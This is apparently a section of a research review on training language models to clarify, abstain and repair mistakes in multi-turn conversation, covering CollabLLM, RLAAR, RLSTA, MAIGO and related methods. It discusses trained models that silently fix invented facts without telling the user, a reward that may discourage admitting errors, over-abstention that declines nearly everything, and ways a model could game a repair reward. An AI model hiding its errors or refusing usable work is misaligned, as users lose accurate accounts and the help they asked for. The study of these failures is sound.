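Fixing a conversation that has gone wrong does not change the model, so it will tend to make the same kind of mistake in the next one. Training can change a model's behaviour, but it strengthens whatever the reward measures, and the usual rewards favour guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Preference training makes models ask fewer questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is because raters prefer a complete answer, even one that assumes too much, to a clarifying question. Raters never see the next turn, where the question would lead to a better answer.

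*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once, but the code also puts everything in lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asks which method the user prefers. A model that rated helpfulness gave the code a higher score. A score for completing the task was zero for both replies, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code only when the score also covered the turns that followed.

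Zhang and colleagues let the conversation run for another turn before anyone chooses the better reply. Suppose ten users ask for a train "next Friday", and six mean the 11th while four mean the 18th. Offering a train on the 11th satisfies six. Asking "The 11th or the 18th?" can satisfy all ten, if the assistant then finds the right trains. If all ten had meant the 11th, the two replies would tie, and Zhang and colleagues award ties to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask pointless questions. In tests with simulated users and factual questions, three small models trained this way scored 4 to 5 percent higher than with ordinary preference labels on a measure of how well their answers covered what different users meant.

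Rewarding only correct results has a similar problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on sharded conversations. When they rewarded only a correct final answer, the model did better in conversation, but the share of cases in which it recognised that facts were missing fell from 23.0 to 17.4 percent. The model can't tell which message will be the last, so the safest way to earn the reward is to answer every time.

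### Rewarding questions and patience

CollabLLM rewards a reply for the conversation it leads to:

reward for a reply = average of R* over the conversations that could follow it

The reward R* combines the result of the task, a penalty for length, and another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. A language model plays the user, since real people can't act out thousands of continuations. Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead was a good compromise between benefit and computation.

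What the model learns from this reward depends on how the simulated user behaves. Suppose the right train earns 1 and each extra turn subtracts 0.1. Asking which Friday the user means then earns 0.9. Guessing the 11th, which is right 60 percent of the time, earns 0.96 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9) if the simulated user always objects to a wrong date at once. If the simulated user misses half of the wrong dates, guessing earns only 0.78. Training with a very alert simulated user would therefore lead the model to guess, although many real users would miss the mistake.

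Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to work with simulated users on documents, code and hard maths problems. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5 percent over the same model instructed to ask questions. On maths, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent.

In a test of CollabLLM, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People who used CollabLLM reported 17.6 percent higher satisfaction and spent 10.4 percent less time than those who used the same model without its training. But one participant complained that CollabLLM "asked me to repeat information I had already given it".

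The model also asked more unneeded questions. On reading questions outside its training, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent, but also on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. If failing to ask a needed question is as bad as asking an unneeded one, the change is an improvement only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous.

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model more directly to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. Their method, ACT, starts from conversations with the right choice labeled at each turn. It pairs a reply that makes this choice with one that does the opposite, and training makes the first more likely. The model also writes its own replies. If one of them makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply counts as good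 only if the final answer is acceptable.

This method helps most when labelled conversations are scarce. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned when to ask for clarification and when to answer questions about financial reports. After training on 50 conversations, it scored 82.2 out of 100 with this method and 69.0 by simply imitating the same examples. With 250 conversations, the scores were 89.6 and 86.9.

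RLAAR, a method from Li and colleagues, rewards a model for waiting to answer. It uses 1,000 maths and 1,000 programming problems. In most training conversations, the user eventually supplies every fact, and the model earns a point for a correct final answer. In the rest, the user withholds some facts, and the model earns the point by writing "Abstain". The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several replies to the same conversation and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training starts with conversations that contain two pieces of information and moves up to five as the model improves.

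Before training, Qwen3-8B kept 62.6 percent of its single-message performance in conversation. Afterwards it kept 75.1 percent, and it recognised missing information in 73.4 percent of cases, up from 33.5 percent. Its single-message scores changed by no more than about 3 points on any of the four tasks, and rose on two. Training it to imitate conversations by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely helped, as it then kept 62.7 percent of its single-message performance.

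The balance between the two rewards matters a great deal, as Li and colleagues found when they varied it for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training conversations with facts withheld | Single-message performance kept | Missing facts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
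| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems. When facts were withheld in half of the conversations, the model learned to decline nearly everything, which scored very well for caution but was useless to the user.

An abstention also doesn't tell the user what is missing. The simulated user in the experiments supplies the next fact anyway, but a real traveller who reads "I can't book this yet" may not realise that "next Friday" is the problem.

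### Rewarding the answer the model would have given

Asking and waiting reduce new errors, but a model that has already made one needs to recover from it. RLSTA, the method Chen and colleagues developed to break contextual inertia, trains only the last reply in a conversation that has often already gone wrong. (This team is separate from the one behind ACT.)

RLSTA relies on the fact that the model usually does better when it gets everything in one message. Chen and colleagues merge the user's messages into a single instruction and keep a conversation for training only if

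accuracy on the merged instruction > accuracy in the conversation

This filter leaves the cases in which the model could have solved the problem but the conversation got in the way. A right answer then earns one point, and a second reward, the anchor, measures how natural the reply would have been as an answer to the merged instruction. For a reply of n tokens w₁ to wₙ and a merged instruction I:

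anchor = [P(w₁ | I) × P(w₂ | I, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | I, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]^(1/n)

The original, untrained model supplies these probabilities. Taking the nth root keeps long replies from scoring lower just for being long. In the physical therapy example, where the model had invented insurance coverage, a reply in which John pays only 20 percent would score badly because the merged instruction includes nothing about insurance.

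The training data came from 800 school maths problems, which yielded 500 conversations for the Qwen models and 600 for Llama. In most of them the user adds facts, and in the others the user corrects facts that were wrong at the start. The algorithm is again GRPO, with eight replies per conversation and one eighth of the anchor added to the reward. The table gives average accuracy over maths with added facts, maths with corrected facts, and programming, which was not in the training data:

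| Model | Before training | GRPO, right answers only | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 47.3% | 49.8% |

Rewarding right answers without the anchor produced between 60 and 88 percent of the improvement, so the anchor is useful but not the main cause. But training with only the anchor worked about as well, which could make the method usable where no program can check the answer. Single-message maths accuracy never fell by more than 0.9 percent.

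There is also some direct evidence that models repair errors better after RLSTA. Before training, they stuck to earlier replies, whether good or bad. After training, they still built closely on the good ones but departed more from the bad ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on sharded maths, where it scored 43.3 percent, compared with 44.3 percent for the untrained model and 65.4 percent for the same model trained with RLSTA. CollabLLM may not have performed at its best, since it was tested as a rival method, but the result suggests that learning to ask good questions doesn't by itself teach a model to use the answers.

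### Learning from a cleaned history

A model can learn from a teacher that supplies probabilities for each next token, rather than from a single score for the whole reply. This is called distillation, and it usually needs a stronger model as the teacher. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) use the model as its own teacher.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates conversations in which the assistant either waits or asks for a specific missing fact, and answers only once it has all the facts. In the second, the teacher gets all the facts in one list, while the student gets them over several turns, along with its own earlier replies. Training moves the student's probabilities for the final answer towards the teacher's.

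The training problems were school maths. Accuracy on 103 test problems was as follows:

| Model | One list, before | Several turns, before | Several turns, after | One list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 88.0% |

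The models reached 92 to 100 percent of their original single-list accuracy in conversation. Chen, Wu and Leskovec also report how much of the gap training closed:

recovery = (several turns, after − several turns, before) / (one list, before − several turns, before)

For Qwen2.5-7B, this is 19.8 / 26.1, or 76 percent. It ranged from 75 to 100 percent across the five models. The smallest model recovered fully but lost 7.6 points when it got the facts in one list. OLMo lost 4.4 points, which could be chance with so few problems.

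Part of this gain comes from attempting an answer more often rather than from recovering from errors. In 22.2 percent of conversations before training, Llama 3.1 8B received all the facts but never attempted an answer afterward. Training cut this to 3.3 percent. If the model solved these newly answered problems about as often as the others, they would account for roughly half of its 27-point gain. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives about a sixth of its gain.

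The first training stage, which taught the models to wait, raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 44.7 to 55.6 percent. The second stage raised it to 71.7 percent, but only to 60.0 percent when the training used ready-made earlier replies instead of the model's own. The model evidently needs practice answering after the kind of replies it writes itself. Simply instructing the models to wait lowered the scores of the three smaller ones but raised those of OLMo and Phi-4 by about 7 points, so instructions may work better with stronger models.

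The trained models also improved at database queries and tool calls with a further 45 to 201 examples per task. Phi-4 rose from 38.5 to 82.2 percent on database queries, close to the 85.0 percent it scored when given the facts in one list.

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the replies in the middle of the conversation. (This is not the Zheng group that studied how people check recommendations.) The model writes its own replies in conversations with a simulated user. For each middle reply used in training, the reference is the model's output probabilities when it is given only the user's messages so far. For the last reply, the model is also given a tidy restatement of the whole task when the reference is computed. Replies that differ greatly from the reference count for less, because the reference may be unreliable there. A fifth of the training steps use single messages,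 to preserve the model's ability to handle them.

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each of four tasks, with about 6,400 examples per task. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy in conversation rose from 52.8 to 66.1 percent, while its average on single messages fell from 79.3 to 78.6 percent. The largest single-message loss was 2.3 points, on programming. Without the training of middle replies, the gain was about a third smaller. Accuracy on tool calls improved most, from 17.8 to 46.8 percent, but remained far below the 82.1 percent the trained model scored on single messages.

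In the same tests, GRPO reached 55.2 percent and RLSTA 57.6 percent. RLSTA raised this model's maths score by only 6.5 points, compared with about 22 in its developers' own study. The two studies used different data, and Zheng and colleagues limited every method to 100 training steps, so the methods may rank differently in other conditions.

They also took the untrained model's finished conversations, deleted its earlier replies and had it answer again. Its score on tool calls rose from 16.8 to 54.5 percent, higher than the trained model's score with its replies left in place. On the other three tasks, the trained model scored higher than the untrained model did without its earlier replies. The scoring differed slightly between the two experiments, but training apparently doesn't remove all the harm from earlier tool calls.

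### Do these methods teach repair?

Most of these methods teach a model to avoid mistakes or to stop relying on them, which is only part of repair. Suppose the assistant has already booked the 11th and the user writes, "No, I meant the 18th." Abstaining doesn't help, because the user has just supplied the correct date and wants the booking changed. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to methods like RLAAR, and it is why RLSTA's training includes corrections.

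However, those corrections are always true. The user starts with a wrong number and then gives the right one, so the best policy is to accept every correction. The training never rewards a model for keeping 56 when a user suggests that 7 times 8 is 54. RLSTA raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after corrections from 66.9 to 82.2 percent, but it could also have made the model easier to mislead.

*Found in Conversation* includes a small test, on 20 problems, in which the user states false values and later withdraws them. After training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5 percent with this user and 71.0 percent with the ordinary one. The small difference is reassuring about the model's ability to handle changing facts. But the model has learned to wait before answering, so it may often have had no answer of its own to retract when the correction came.

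Models trained with these methods can also correct an error without telling the user. After RLSTA, the model correctly answers that John's therapy cost $3,000, but its published reply doesn't mention that it invented the insurance in its previous message. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a company's profit margin without giving its revenue. The trained model makes up a revenue of 500,000, then replaces it with 100,000 when the user supplies the real figure. It couldn't mention the change because its instructions for this task allowed only function calls.

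RLSTA's anchor may even discourage a model from disclosing its errors. The merged instruction contains no earlier booking, so a sentence such as "I wrongly booked the 11th" would be a strange answer to it. For example, if a reply has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its anchor score is 0.8. Adding a 15-token explanation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 lowers the score to about 0.44. Both replies get a full point for the right answer, but the anchor adds 0.10 to the reply without the explanation and only 0.06 to the reply with it. These probabilities are invented, but even a small difference matters because GRPO compares replies within a group and rescales the differences. If all eight replies are right, this difference determines which kind the training encourages.

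The two distillation methods have a similar weakness. The teacher in *Found in Conversation* has no earlier reply to take back, and MAIGO removes earlier replies from its references.

The instructions for the simulated user in MAIGO's tests describe a lazy person in a hurry who reveals at most one fact at a time and never asks a question. The tests therefore contain none of the repair requests that people most often make of each other, such as "Are you sure?" or "Which Friday did you book?" CollabLLM's reward includes a model's rating of interactivity, and that model may rate a question highly even if the person has already answered it. Real users can also like questions for the wrong reasons. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered an assistant's questions were more satisfied but checked its recommendations less.

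### What a reward for timely repair would have to score

The evidence suggests six things to score besides the final answer.

- **Detection:** whether the assistant notices an error when the conversation contains evidence of it, even if the user hasn't objected.
- **Delay:** how many turns pass between the mistake and the repair, since later bookings may come to depend on it.
- **Unneeded interruptions:** how often the assistant asks or raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Without this, a model could learn to question everything.
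- **Resistance to false corrections:** whether the assistant keeps a right answer when a user wrongly disputes it.
- **Revision of dependent claims:** whether it also changes, or offers to change, everything that relied on the mistake.
- **Disclosure:** whether it tells the user what was wrong and what has changed.

Take the conversation in which the assistant has booked a train and a hotel for the 11th and the user, asking for a restaurant, mentions a brother who lands on the 18th. The user does in fact want to travel on the 18th. Compare two replies:

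- **Silent:** "I've reserved a table for Friday 18 December at 7.30."
- **Displayed:** "I've reserved a table for Friday 18 December at 7.30. I had taken next Friday to mean the 11th, so your train and hotel are booked for the wrong week. Shall I move them to the 18th?"

Both replies get full marks on a test that scores only the restaurant booking. The table below starts from 10 points for a correct booking and subtracts penalties. The penalty sizes are invented.

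| What the reward scores | Penalty | Silent | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right table | None (10 points) | 10 | 10 |
| Detection | 3 if the assistant misses the error | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 1 per turn since the mistake | −2 | −2 |
| Unneeded interruptions | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| False corrections accepted | 3 each | 0 | 0 |
| Dependent bookings left wrong | 2 each | −4 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 2 if the user isn't told | −2 | 0 |
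| **Total** | | **2** | **8** |

The silent reply gets credit for detection because it uses the right date, but the assistant may simply have copied the 18th from the remark about the brother.

If good repairs earned points, an assistant could score higher by booking the wrong date and apologising nicely than by getting it right. If the scoring only subtracts points for bad repairs, an assistant that asks "The 11th or the 18th?" at the start and books everything correctly gets the full 10 points, more than either reply above.

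This conversation alone can't test every component, because an assistant that always suspects a mistake would do very well in it. Training would need matched versions, so that the best policy across all of them is to check the evidence each time. In one version, the user did mean the 11th and the brother lands that day, so asking again about the date interrupts the user needlessly. In another, the assistant has correctly booked everything for Friday the 18th, and the user asks, "Isn't the 18th a Thursday?" An assistant that moves the bookings to the 19th has accepted a false correction and made several new errors.

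Researchers could score most of this automatically if they planted the mistakes themselves. They would know when each mistake began and which bookings depended on it, and a program could check whether those bookings had changed. Disclosure is harder to score because a person or model has to read the reply. The reply should name the wrong date and the bookings it affected, because the user needs both to check the repair, so a vague "Sorry for any confusion" shouldn't count.

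The simulated users would also have to vary. Some should object at once, some should notice the wrong date only after the third booking, and some never. CollabLLM could use such a reward, since Wu and colleagues designed R* so that others could add to it. But looking two turns ahead from the train booking would cover only the hotel and the restaurant, and would miss the user having to undo all three bookings after finally seeing the date.
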